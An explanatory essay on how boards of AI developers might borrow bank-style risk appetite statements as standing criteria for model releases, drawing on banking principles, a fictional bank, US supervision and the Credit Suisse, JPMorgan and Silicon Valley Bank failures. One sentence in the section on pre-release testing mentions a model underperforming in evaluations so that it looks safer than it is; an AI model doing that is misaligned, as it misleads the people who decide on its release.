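# Board-approved risk appetite statements as standing criteria for AI model releases

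## What a risk appetite statement is and why an AI developer's board might want one

A risk appetite statement is a document in which a company's board sets out in advance what kinds of risk, and how much, the company may take in pursuit of its goals. Managers can then act within those limits without asking permission each time. The practice comes mainly from banking. Its standard reference is *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board wrote it after concluding that few institutions had a framework that anyone could act on or measure against.

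Companies that build the most capable AI models must repeatedly decide whether to release the next one. A board could handle these decisions the way a bank's board handles lending or trading, by approving standing release criteria, the conditions under which management may release a model without asking the board again.

The first reason for doing so is how often a board meets compared with how often a developer releases models. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board of Google's parent company met eight times in 2025, or once every six and a half weeks on average, and acted once more by written consent. In October it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once before the year ended. Google's change log for programmers (2026) lists the following new models in the main Gemini line, leaving out finished versions of models already in preview.

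| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | – |
| 3 March | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 12 |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 63 |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 41 |

Releases are 39 days apart on average, so a board that meets every 46 days meets only slightly less often than models come out. But releases can be bunched together. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash all came out within 43 days, and a board meeting at Alphabet's 2025 pace, at even intervals, would have met at most once in that time.

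The table also leaves out most of what Google shipped. The log shows releases on 28 days between 19 February and 13 October, about one every nine days, including image, voice, music and robotics models, agents, and previews that became finished products. Some changes that matter for risk involve no new model. On 24 June Google gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was then five weeks old, a tool for operating browsers, phones and desktop computers. On 8 October it retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after launch, and began automatically sending requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. Anyone drafting criteria has to decide early which of these events count as releases.

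Like Google, Anthropic releases models often. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show eleven model launch dates between 7 April and 9 November, about one every three weeks. Three of those launches (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) fell within 15 days.

A board in this position can decide every release itself, let management decide and report afterwards, or approve conditions in advance and let management release whatever meets them.

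Deciding every release gives the board the most formal control, but it requires part-time directors to meet at short notice, every few weeks, to read technical reports against a launch deadline. Directors in that position will tend to take management's word. Bank supervisors know this pattern, and the Financial Stability Board tells them to look through board minutes for signs of a "rubber stamp". A board might still decide a handful of the most consequential releases itself, but it can hardly do the same for routine ones, such as a faster speech model.

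Reporting to the board after release has the opposite fault, because the board gives its view when customers are already building on the model. A developer can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but this disrupts those customers. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at some point after their launch on 9 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can no longer withdraw the model.

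The argument for approving release conditions in advance is that directors can set them before they are under pressure to protect revenue from a particular launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a launch for which the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a revenue shortfall that quarter. Sharma, who sits on an international AI standards committee, wants boards to specify beforehand who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can authorise an override. The article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that companies which do this behave better, though its reasoning about timing seems right.

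The drawback of setting criteria in advance is that the board cannot examine August's model, which nobody has built yet. The release decision will therefore depend on how the board words the statement.

In practice, companies mix these options. In Anthropic's current arrangement, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board's approval is needed only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on how little risk Anthropic's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that will have the right to elect most of the directors, must then approve as well.

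### Five terms and one household

The Financial Stability Board wrote its definitions for banks, but they apply to anyone with something to lose. A couple with $40,000 in savings, for example, might need $25,000 of it to be certain of covering a year's rent and car loan payments.

Their risk capacity is $15,000. For a bank, risk capacity is the most risk it can take on with its present resources before it breaks a constraint, such as a capital rule, a need for ready cash, or an obligation to depositors and customers.

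Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk an institution is willing to take, within its capacity, to reach its goals. The couple are willing to lose up to $6,000 in a bad year for the chance of a better return than a deposit account pays. They deliberately set that figure well below the loss they could survive.

When they write this down and both agree to it, they have a risk appetite statement. It contains the number, along with rules that a number can't express, such as never borrowing money to invest. Under the official definition, a risk appetite statement likewise includes both quantitative measures and qualitative statements, and it also covers risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation.

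Risk limits divide the total allowed risk among the people and activities that take it on. For example, one partner manages a share fund and may put at most $4,000 at risk there. The other handles loans to relatives and may have at most $2,000 outstanding.

The risk profile is how much risk the couple are carrying on a given day. On 1 March the fund holds $9,000 of shares. They have agreed to assume that a bad year would cut share prices by 40%, a loss of $3,600. A brother also owes them $1,500, so their profile is $5,100 against an appetite of $6,000, and each partner is within the limit. Banks calculate this figure gross and, where appropriate, net of anything that reduces the exposure. If the brother has left a $500 guitar as security, the loan counts as $1,500 gross and $1,000 net.

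By June the shares have risen and the fund is worth $11,000. A 40% fall would now cost $4,400, which is over the $4,000 limit. The partners have breached the limit without buying or deciding anything. Their gross total is $5,900, still just under the appetite, so the breach serves as a warning while they still have room to act. The Financial Stability Board insists on measurable limits for much the same reason, since without them a firm can unknowingly exceed its capacity as market conditions change.

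Two features of the example do not carry over easily to AI. The couple could estimate their possible losses because share prices have a long record that includes bad years. Nobody has a comparable record for, say, the misuse of an AI model by someone trying to make a weapon. The couple were also risking their own money, whereas the worst harms from an AI model would fall mostly on people with no connection to the developer. Banks measure capacity against a firm's resources and obligations, so a board that adopted their definition unchanged could conclude that it has a large capacity for risk even when other people would bear most of the losses.

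### What happens before an AI release

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer tests it for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies and finds three concerns in most of them: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a published set of biology questions. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a model that underperforms in the test will look safer than it is. Developers usually test during training, just before release, and again afterwards.

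A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer says stronger protection is needed. OpenAI, for instance, has set one at the point where a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy allows the release of such a model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. Reaching a threshold is therefore not a breach in itself, but releasing the model without those safeguards would be.

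Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it routed questions on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic's release notes describe Claude Mythos 5.2 as having the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it. Developers also protect the weights against theft, since a thief could run a copy elsewhere without any of the filters. As in the household example, a model's risk before safeguards is the gross figure, and the residual risk after them is the net figure.

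A developer's safety framework states what the company tests for, where its thresholds lie, and what protection each threshold requires. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a release. California now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds.

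These frameworks already contain much of what standing release criteria need, but an AI developer's board would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes describes its safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", without specifying in that sentence what level is acceptable or who decided it. In a bank, the board sets that level in the risk appetite statement.

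### Two conditions

A risk appetite statement can work only if someone other than its author can tell whether a model meets its criteria. If the couple had written "a sensible amount in shares", the partner running the fund could have kept buying in good faith, and the other could not have shown that anything was wrong. Clear wording matters even more for an AI developer, because the people who apply the criteria will often be the same people who want to launch the model. The Financial Stability Board asks that limits not be "ambiguous, or subjective", and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, risk tiers should be measurable. Neither requirement rules out qualitative criteria. The banking principles accept qualitative assessment for risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputation, provided that the result still counts as a measurement.

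Some developers have deliberately chosen looser wording. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework, as quoted by METR, because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of how to assess these risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical test scores. Microsoft has a point, since a precise score on the wrong test is of little use. But when a threshold depends on whether help to a novice is "meaningful", the person who interprets that word at launch makes the decision, whatever the board approved beforehand.

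The other condition is that the board must learn in time when a model does not meet a criterion. A quarterly report would have reached Alphabet's directors after Gemini 3.7 Flash's eight-week life had ended. Banks deal with this through escalation, which means reporting a breach to someone with more authority. The Financial Stability Board makes the chief risk officer responsible for promptly reporting serious breaches to the bank's board, and has internal auditors check that this happens. Sharma wants a stricter rule for AI releases, under which whoever overrides a safeguard must be named and must record the reasons before the release.

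The second condition depends on the first. The share-fund partner could report a breach in June without accusing anyone of bad judgement, because $4,400 is more than $4,000. When a safety researcher believes a model has exceeded a vaguely worded limit, the researcher and any executives who disagree have only their opinions to go on. If the executives decide the model is within the limit, the company's records will show no breach to report to the board.

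## How a bank's board sets limits and lets management act

Bank supervisors began to press for risk appetite statements after the financial crisis of 2008. In October 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, a body of supervisors from several countries, reported on what had gone wrong inside large firms. It found that some boards and senior managers had failed to decide how much risk was acceptable, to measure the firm's risk against that level, or to stay within it. Firms had also given risk-takers more status than the staff responsible for controlling them, and many had patchy computer systems that made risk hard to measure.

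In February 2013, the Financial Stability Board published its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance*, which examined how far banks and their supervisors had corrected this. The Financial Stability Board (2013) wrote in its announcement of the review that the crisis had exposed weaknesses in boards, in firm-wide risk management and in the independent assessment of both. One of the review's five recommendations called for guidance on risk appetite and a common set of definitions, and the principles followed in November.

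Banks had commented on a draft in between. Portilla (2013), in *IIF Response to FSB’s Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, replied for the Institute of International Finance, a trade association of large financial firms. The reply is mostly friendly, but Portilla objects that parts of the draft gave directors work that belongs to managers. The final text differs from the draft on this point in its treatment of breaches.

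### Drafting and approving the total

Wexcombe, a fictional bank, lends to companies, trades bonds and processes payments. Its chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer write the risk appetite statement together, as the Financial Stability Board recommends, and the chief risk officer takes it to the board. Under the draft, Wexcombe is willing to lose more than $500 million in at most one year in ten.

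Such a sentence allows Wexcombe to lose more than $500 million in the worst tenth of years, and it sets no limit on how much more. If the bank uses its whole appetite every year and each year's losses are independent, a director who serves for five years has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one loss above $500 million. A board that worries about rarer disasters needs a separate limit for them, such as a maximum loss in a one-in-a-hundred year.

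The Financial Stability Board also wants a statement to hold up in bad conditions. It gives the example of a bank that loses access to all unsecured borrowing for up to twelve months. It asks firms to write down the main assumptions behind their plans. Suppose Wexcombe's figure assumes that 3% of its corporate borrowers default in a bad year. If 5% then default in an ordinary year, any director who has read the statement can see that the $500 million is based on a bad estimate.

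At some firms, senior management approved the statement and the board only "received" or "noted" it. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), boards that approve a statement tend to understand the firm's risk appetite better. The FSB gives no figures, and the cause could run the other way, since directors who already follow risk closely are probably more likely to insist on a vote. Still, directors can more easily send a draft back when they have to vote on it than when they only note it.

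After approving the statement, directors should check that the annual business plan and pay schemes fit it, and use it when discussing mergers, acquisitions and growth in specific products. They should question managers about any activity outside it and regularly compare the firm's actual risk with the agreed levels. Portilla suggested that boards would benefit more from reports on results that had exceeded the appetite, or that management expected to exceed it. The Financial Stability Board kept the broader duty of regular comparison. This was sensible, because a board that sees only the exceptions won't notice a limit so high that nobody comes near it.

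### Dividing the total into limits

Wexcombe's executives divide the $500 million into limits of $250 million for lending, $150 million for bond trading, and $100 million for payments, where the losses come from fraud and system failures. Under the principles, the chief risk officer sets these limits with the other two executives, and the board makes sure they reflect what it approved. The chief financial officer builds the limits into budgets and pay, and the head of each business is accountable for staying within its limit.

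The Financial Stability Board says a limit should be specific, measurable, reportable and "frequency-based", fit the shape of the actual portfolio, and be based on forward-looking assumptions. Its principles do not define "frequency-based", which could mean that the limit refers to how often a loss occurs or that staff measure risk against it at fixed intervals.

The other qualities are easier to see in the trading limit. If Wexcombe capped the face value of the bonds its traders hold, it would treat a three-month government bill like a thirty-year corporate bond, which can lose far more. A cap on estimated loss accounts for the difference. The estimate also has to cover future losses on the bonds the desk holds today, because last year's losses may have been small only because markets were calm.

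Limits should also cover concentrations, such as heavy lending to one industry or country. A firm may look at what its competitors do, but it should not simply copy their limits or fall back on the regulatory minimum. It also has to decide how many limits to set, since each one takes resources to monitor. Portilla reports that some firms had so many measures that they struggled to hold individual businesses to account.

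The same letter points out that managers control some quantities much better than others. A bank can decide how much to lend, but it has less control in advance over the average size of its loans relative to the value of the property securing them, because that depends on which customers apply and on property prices. The average can therefore exceed its limit without anyone choosing to raise it, as the couple's share fund did, and the bank needs to know this before it assigns blame.

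Wexcombe's three limits add up to exactly $500 million. Adding them assumes that all three businesses have their bad year at the same time. If their losses were independent and followed normal distributions centred on zero, the bank's one-in-ten loss would be the square root of 250² + 150² + 100², or about $308 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of businesses, it would be about $415 million. The board can treat the difference from $500 million as a safety margin or allow larger limits.

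One of Portilla's main objections was that the draft seemed to treat limits as shares of a fixed total. Risks in one business sometimes offset risks in another, so a bank that raises one limit and cuts the other by the same amount can weaken the offset and increase its total risk.

Adding up the businesses' figures can also understate the bank's risk. Suppose each of Wexcombe's three businesses had an 8% chance of losing $600 million in any year and otherwise lost nothing. Each business's loss in a one-in-ten year would be zero, because the disaster is rarer than that, so each would report that it was using none of its limit. But if the disasters struck independently, the bank would have a 22% chance (1 − 0.92³) of losing $600 million or more in a given year, far outside its appetite. A board worried mainly about rare and very large harm should be wary of limits of this form.

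The Financial Stability Board asks firms to consider how risks interact and compound, and to stress-test the whole institution as well as its parts. That would catch the problem if the test included the disaster.

### When a desk nears its limit

Wexcombe sets a warning level at 80% of every limit ($120 million for bond trading), so staff know what counts as close to the limit. The principles do not mention warning levels by name, but they require executives to act in time on exposures that are "close to" a limit as well as on those beyond it.

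On Monday, the trading desk's estimated loss in a one-in-ten year is $90 million. The desk spends the week buying long-dated bonds, and by Friday the estimate is $130 million. That is above the warning level but $20 million below the limit.

The head of trading must tell the chief risk officer the same day. The news should not surprise the chief risk officer, whose staff calculate the figure independently of the desk, and business heads have a duty not to interfere with them. The head of trading may sell some bonds, buy protection against a fall in their price, or keep them. The desk may even use the last $20 million. The chief risk officer can ask what the desk intends and can alert the chief executive, but has no breach to take to the board.

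The bank as a whole is also within bounds. Lending stands at $190 million and payments at $60 million, so the simple total has risen from $340 million to $380 million, still below the bank-wide warning level of $400 million.

| What the figures show | Who hears of it | Who may act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading at $90m | The board, in its regular report | The head of trading, freely within the limit |
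| Trading at $130m, above the warning level | The chief risk officer, the same day | The head of trading, who may cut the risk, hold it, or use the remaining $20m |
| Trading at $155m, a breach | The chief risk officer and chief executive at once, and the board if the breach puts the bank's total at risk | The head of trading must cut the risk, unless the executives agree to move unused room from another business |
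| Whole bank at $510m, beyond its appetite | The board and the bank's supervisor | The executives must bring the total down, and only the board may raise the $500m |

The 80% figure and the same-day deadline are Wexcombe's own rules. The rest of the table follows the Financial Stability Board's allocation of duties, which requires the chief executive to have a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches.

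A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Between Monday and Friday the desk's figure rose by $10 million per trading day, so at the same pace it would reach $150 million the following Tuesday, giving the bank two trading days to respond. If the bank measured the desk's risk only once a month, it could miss both the warning and the breach. An AI developer that used a similar warning level would have to allow for larger jumps, since a new model can differ from the last one tested by more than the gap between the warning level and the limit.

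Under the draft principles, directors who learned of a breach were to "discuss and determine actions to be taken, if any". Portilla objected that a board meets periodically and does not manage risk from day to day. Nobody can know beforehand what will cause a breach or which remedy will work, so managers need latitude in how they respond. Under the final text, the board should "discuss and monitor to ensure appropriate action is taken". Managers therefore choose the remedy, and directors make sure that they have chosen one and that it is working. A board that wants to govern by standing criteria needs the same arrangement, because otherwise it has to decide how to respond to every breach.

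Internal auditors check everyone else, including the chief risk officer. They check that staff report breaches, test the methods behind the measurements, and tell the board of serious failings. At Wexcombe an auditor could take a year of daily trading figures, find nine occasions when the desk went above $120 million, and look for nine reports to the chief risk officer. If there were only six, three warnings had gone unreported.

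The draft called for annual assessments and validations, which Portilla thought went beyond what internal auditors usually do and what many firms had the staff for. The final principles call for assessments "periodically" and allow an outside assessor to do them.

### Risks without a good number

Money laundering, mistreatment of customers and damage to reputation do not fit easily into a sum like Wexcombe's. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to explain in writing why they take or avoid each of these risks, and to set boundaries or indicators for monitoring it.

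Wexcombe might write that it has no appetite for selling customers products they do not understand. Every director would vote for that, but the statement alone wouldn't show them whether the bank was complying. So the bank adds two indicators. Staff must report to the board any quarter with more than forty upheld complaints about misleading sales, and any sale of a new product before the compliance department has signed it off. Neither indicator measures whether customers understand what they buy, and the bank could reduce complaints by making it tedious to complain. But the sales department can't dispute that there were forty-one upheld complaints, or that a sale took place before the sign-off.

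Portilla welcomed the option to express limits in words, adding that the boundaries of acceptable risk are often qualitative and sometimes impossible to quantify. For such risks, some firms speak of "tolerance" rather than "appetite" to avoid suggesting that they want fraud or scandal.

Outsiders see few of a commercial bank's limits. Portilla asked the Financial Stability Board to make clear that firms need not disclose confidential business information, and under the final principles firms are expected to share only non-confidential information. Public institutions publish more of their limits, some of which are easier for an outsider to apply than others.

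The World Bank's main lending arm has a minimum ratio of equity to loans. Its directors lowered the minimum from 20% to 19% in 2023, and to 18% in October 2024, so that the bank could lend more. Anyone with the accounts can work out roughly how close the bank is to the minimum. Because the limit is a number, it is also hard to present a change in risk appetite as a clarification.

Norway's finance ministry sets a different kind of limit for Norges Bank, the central bank, which invests the country's oil fund. The bank may depart from a benchmark index as long as the expected volatility of the difference in returns stays within 1.25 percentage points a year. At the limit, if the differences are normally distributed, the gap between the fund's return and the index's should be within 1.25 points of its expected value in about two years out of three. This limit is as exact as the World Bank's,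 but applying it requires a statistical model and past prices, and two competent analysts could get somewhat different answers.

NASA, the US space agency, has stated its appetite for risk in words. In its 2004 rules for uncrewed spacecraft and instruments, it sorted missions into four classes and accepted very low risk in Class A, low in B, medium in C and high in D. On their own, these labels would be as open to argument as "a sensible amount in shares".

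But NASA attached engineering requirements to each class. Class A designers needed a formal waiver to leave a critical single point of failure, a part whose failure alone would defeat the mission's main purpose. In the other classes, designers could leave one if they reduced the danger, for example with highly reliable parts and extra testing. A reviewer from another team can search a design for single points of failure without deciding what "very low" means, and designers who want an exception must ask someone with more authority.

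The World Bank's ratio is the easiest of these limits to use, because it needs neither a model nor a judgement about wording. NASA's classes are almost as easy to use for a decision about a single mission. But no one can combine three Class B missions and two Class D missions into a total and compare it with the risk the agency as a whole is willing to take. Wexcombe can at least attempt that calculation, though correlation makes it difficult.

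An AI developer that cannot estimate the probability of harm could still copy NASA's method and tie each risk level it describes in words to a requirement that an outsider can check. But its board would still not know the combined risk from everything the company has released.

### How supervisors made the standards enforceable

The Financial Stability Board cannot give banks orders, so it relies on national supervisors to see that they follow its principles. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already started its own programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks. The OCC (2025) dates the programme to 2010, three years before the principles, and turned it into formal guidelines in 2014. The American standards therefore developed more in parallel with the international ones than from them, though the procedure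 is much the same.

The OCC can enforce the guidelines, even though they are worded with "should" throughout, because it adopted them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section lets the agency demand a corrective plan from a bank that falls short, and issue an order if the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. As published in OCC (2023), the guidelines apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, certain affiliates, and any smaller bank that the agency considers highly complex or unusually risky.

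The guidelines are more specific than the international principles on several points. The board or its risk committee must review and approve the risk appetite statement at least once a year. The risk function must report to them at least quarterly on how the bank's risk compares with its appetite, and more often if the risks are large or volatile. The bank must grade breaches by severity and set out when and how staff will inform the board, the auditors and the OCC. It must also describe in writing how it has resolved or will resolve each breach, and set consequences that reflect the size, frequency and recurrence of breaches.

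The OCC also protects staff who report bad news. The head of risk has unrestricted access to the board, which approves that person's appointment, removal and pay. No executive from a revenue-earning unit may oversee the risk function. The risk function must tell the board when its assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's. Without that last rule, a chief executive could overrule the risk function without the directors knowing about the disagreement.

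Under another provision, banks should build the risk appetite statement and the limits into their process for approving new and modified products, which is similar to approving an AI release. A product team then has to show that its proposal fits what the board has already agreed.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to exempt most of these banks. The proposal (*Federal Register*, 2025) would raise the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets and cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. The OCC refers to the "extreme prescriptiveness" of the guidelines, citing examples such as the rules on when the risk function must take problems to the board and on how a bank handles breaches. It argues that exempted banks could design arrangements to suit their business, and that their directors would have more time for strategy and the largest risks. The OCC also asks whether it should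 rescind the guidelines altogether.

The OCC's bulletins through 2 December (OCC, 2026) include no final version, so the 2014 guidelines still apply at the old threshold. The agency has moved faster on related rules. In the spring it withdrew companion guidelines on how large banks should plan for recovery from severe stress, and barred regulators from using reputation risk (OCC, 2026), which the 2014 guidelines list among the eight kinds of risk that a bank's framework should cover.

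A rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised in August 2026 may matter more in practice. It restricts "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms examiners use to make a bank fix something. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may now issue one only if the bank has broken a banking-related law or regulation or has departed from prudent practice. A departure counts only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses as informal observations, which nobody has to show to the board. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

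Suppose Wexcombe's risk staff had failed to record three of the nine warnings. Unless this broke a law or regulation, an examiner could now formally criticize it only by connecting it to likely financial harm. The change addresses a complaint bankers and their advisers had made for years. The *Federal Register* notice quotes Jeremy Newell, who told a House subcommittee in 2023 that supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" and neglected the financial condition those processes were meant to protect.

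The complaint has some merit for banks, since a supervisor can examine capital, losses and cash directly instead of relying on paperwork. An AI developer's board has no such measure of harm, so it would have to rely much more on the kind of process that the OCC now considers too burdensome for most large banks, and it would have to enforce that process without a bank examiner's help. Even under close supervision, some banks with approved limits and full reporting lines lost far more than their directors had agreed to.

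## How approved limits failed at banks

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client defaulted in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. All three banks had risk limits and staff who measured risk against them. Official or commissioned inquiries later found that employees had known of breaches well before the worst losses.

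### Credit Suisse left a breach open for eight months

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It dealt with Credit Suisse largely through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gain on a set of shares and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos had to put up only a fraction of the shares' value as collateral. If prices fell further than the collateral covered and Archegos could not pay, Credit Suisse would bear the remaining loss.

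Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate what had happened with Archegos. Based on more than 80 interviews, the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found that it had divided the work of setting and enforcing limits much as the Financial Stability Board recommends. A credit risk team, independent of the business, set the limits for Archegos. Prime Services, the unit that served hedge funds, had its own risk staff, who were supposed to keep the client within those limits. Each team had an analyst assigned to Archegos. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists several other units and committees that were meant to watch for this kind of risk.

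One limit covered "potential exposure", the most the bank should lose in a default at a 95% confidence level. Like Wexcombe's limits, that measure excludes the rarest outcomes. A second limit covered the loss in a stress scenario, and breaches of it gave a clear warning. According to *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*, the scenario exposure was over $600 million on 16 July 2020, more than 240% of the limit, which implies a limit of about $250 million. Six days later the exposure was $828 million. Archegos then exceeded its scenario limits almost every week until it defaulted about 35 weeks later, in late March 2021.

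The business and both risk teams at Credit Suisse had the figures, and a committee that oversaw the bank's exposure to clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. According to Fortune (2021), chief executive Thomas Gottstein told reporters that news of the problem never reached the head of the investment bank and that he himself heard of it only at the last moment.

Credit Suisse had several chances to reduce the risk. In spring 2020 the value of Archegos's investments fell from about $3.5 billion to $2 billion, which gave the bank the right to end the swaps. It kept them, and when risk managers asked whether the collateral was still adequate, the business said it was comfortable. The *Final Notice* from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, explains that the collateral terms were also static, so Archegos's leverage could change over time.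 According to Fortune, the bank should in theory have demanded another $3 billion. The head of risk in Prime Services told staff to ask for less than half of that, and Archegos ignored the request. Between 11 and 19 March 2021 the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral at Archegos's request, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, an amount equal to more than two fifths of what it later lost.

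Paul, Weiss found no fraud and no gap in the design of the controls. "The Archegos risks were identified and were conspicuous," the lawyers wrote. They blamed a business focused on short-term profit and risk staff who did not challenge it.

The bank did no better with reputational risk, which it could not easily quantify. Hwang's earlier firm, Tiger Asia, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and Credit Suisse later reviewed twice whether dealing with Archegos could damage its reputation. Paul, Weiss called the first review largely perfunctory and found that the second mostly repeated it. The bank imposed no conditions on Archegos as a result of either review.

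Credit Suisse remained exposed because the swaps stayed in place until someone acted. Standing release criteria can make inaction safer, because a model that fails a criterion stays unreleased while people hesitate. This advantage disappears after release, when stopping the model's use takes a deliberate decision, as ending the swaps did at Credit Suisse.

### JPMorgan raised a limit and then changed the measure

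JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Some of its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, they increased the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after the market's nickname for one of the traders, the "London Whale".

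The office had a limit of $95 million on its value-at-risk, an estimate of the most it should lose in a day on 95% of days. The limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In mid-January the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit, for four days in a row. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The email requesting the increase also said that a new model would soon cut the office's value-at-risk estimate by 44%.

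The office adopted the new model a week later. For the same portfolio on 27 January, value-at-risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The lower figure ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

The analysts who proposed the new model thought the old one overstated risk, and a bank has to be able to replace a bad model. But staff ran the new model through spreadsheets and entered data by hand. The bank's own task force later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but 4.8% of the sum, so the formula made the rate look half as volatile as it was. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

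Even a flawless new model would have given JPMorgan reason to reconsider the limit. The people who set it at $95 million were used to the old model's figures. If a new model halves the figure for the same portfolio, keeping the limit at $95 million doubles the risk the traders may take. To hold the permitted risk constant, JPMorgan would have had to cut the limit to $47.5 million, and the office would still have been in breach at $66 million. Executives could have argued that the old model was too strict and the office should be allowed to take more risk, but that was a decision about risk appetite. They should have made it openly and separately from the decision about which model was more accurate.

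An AI developer could make the same mistake by replacing a test that a model has failed with one it passes. The new test may well be better, but if the board approved a criterion with the old test in mind, it should see the model's results on both before anyone relies on the new one.

The office had limits or advisory levels on five risk measures, including value-at-risk. Between January and April it exceeded them more than 330 times, or about four times per trading day. One limit capped how much the portfolio would lose if companies' borrowing costs rose slightly relative to those of safe borrowers. By mid-April the office had exceeded that limit by more than 1,000%. The subcommittee found that managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of the breaches, and mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

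In February a separate model, used to calculate the bank's capital requirements, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. Staff in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The office also had no limit on its share of any one market, although JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar derivatives, had such limits.

The loss far exceeded anything the bank had agreed to, but it was within the bank's capacity. JPMorgan still reported record net earnings of $21.3 billion for 2012, according to its *Form 8-K* (2013). Its directors cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. A committee of directors also recommended that the board's risk committee receive more systematic reports on model approvals, the setting of significant limits and responses to significant breaches. With such reports in January 2012, directors would have learned that the bank had raised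 a limit and replaced a model within about a week of each other.

### Silicon Valley Bank assumed its deposits would stay longer

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-dated bonds. Depositors could withdraw at any time. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, and depositors have more reason to move their money elsewhere.

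The bank had limits on this risk and had exceeded its long-term ones on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review. One measure was the economic value of equity, which is the value of a bank's assets minus the value of its debts. Banks estimate how far it would fall if interest rates rose, and the estimate depends heavily on how long they expect depositors to keep their money there.

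Suppose a bank's approved limit is a 20% fall in equity if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The bank holds $10 billion of bonds, funded by $9 billion of deposits and $1 billion of equity, and the rate rise would cut the bonds' value by 5%, or $500 million. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, for as long as customers leave them there. If the bank assumes they will stay two years on average, it gains roughly 2% of $9 billion, or $180 million. Its equity then falls by $320 million, or 32%, which breaches the limit. If it assumes four years, the gain is $360 million and its equity falls by only 14%. The bank can therefore end the breach by changing its assumption, without selling any bonds. But if the depositors leave at once, the bank gains nothing from the deposits and loses half its equity.

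In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions about its deposits. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive" and found that the bank had used them to deal with a breach of its risk limit instead of managing the actual risk. Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because it was focused on short-term profit and the risk of falling rates.

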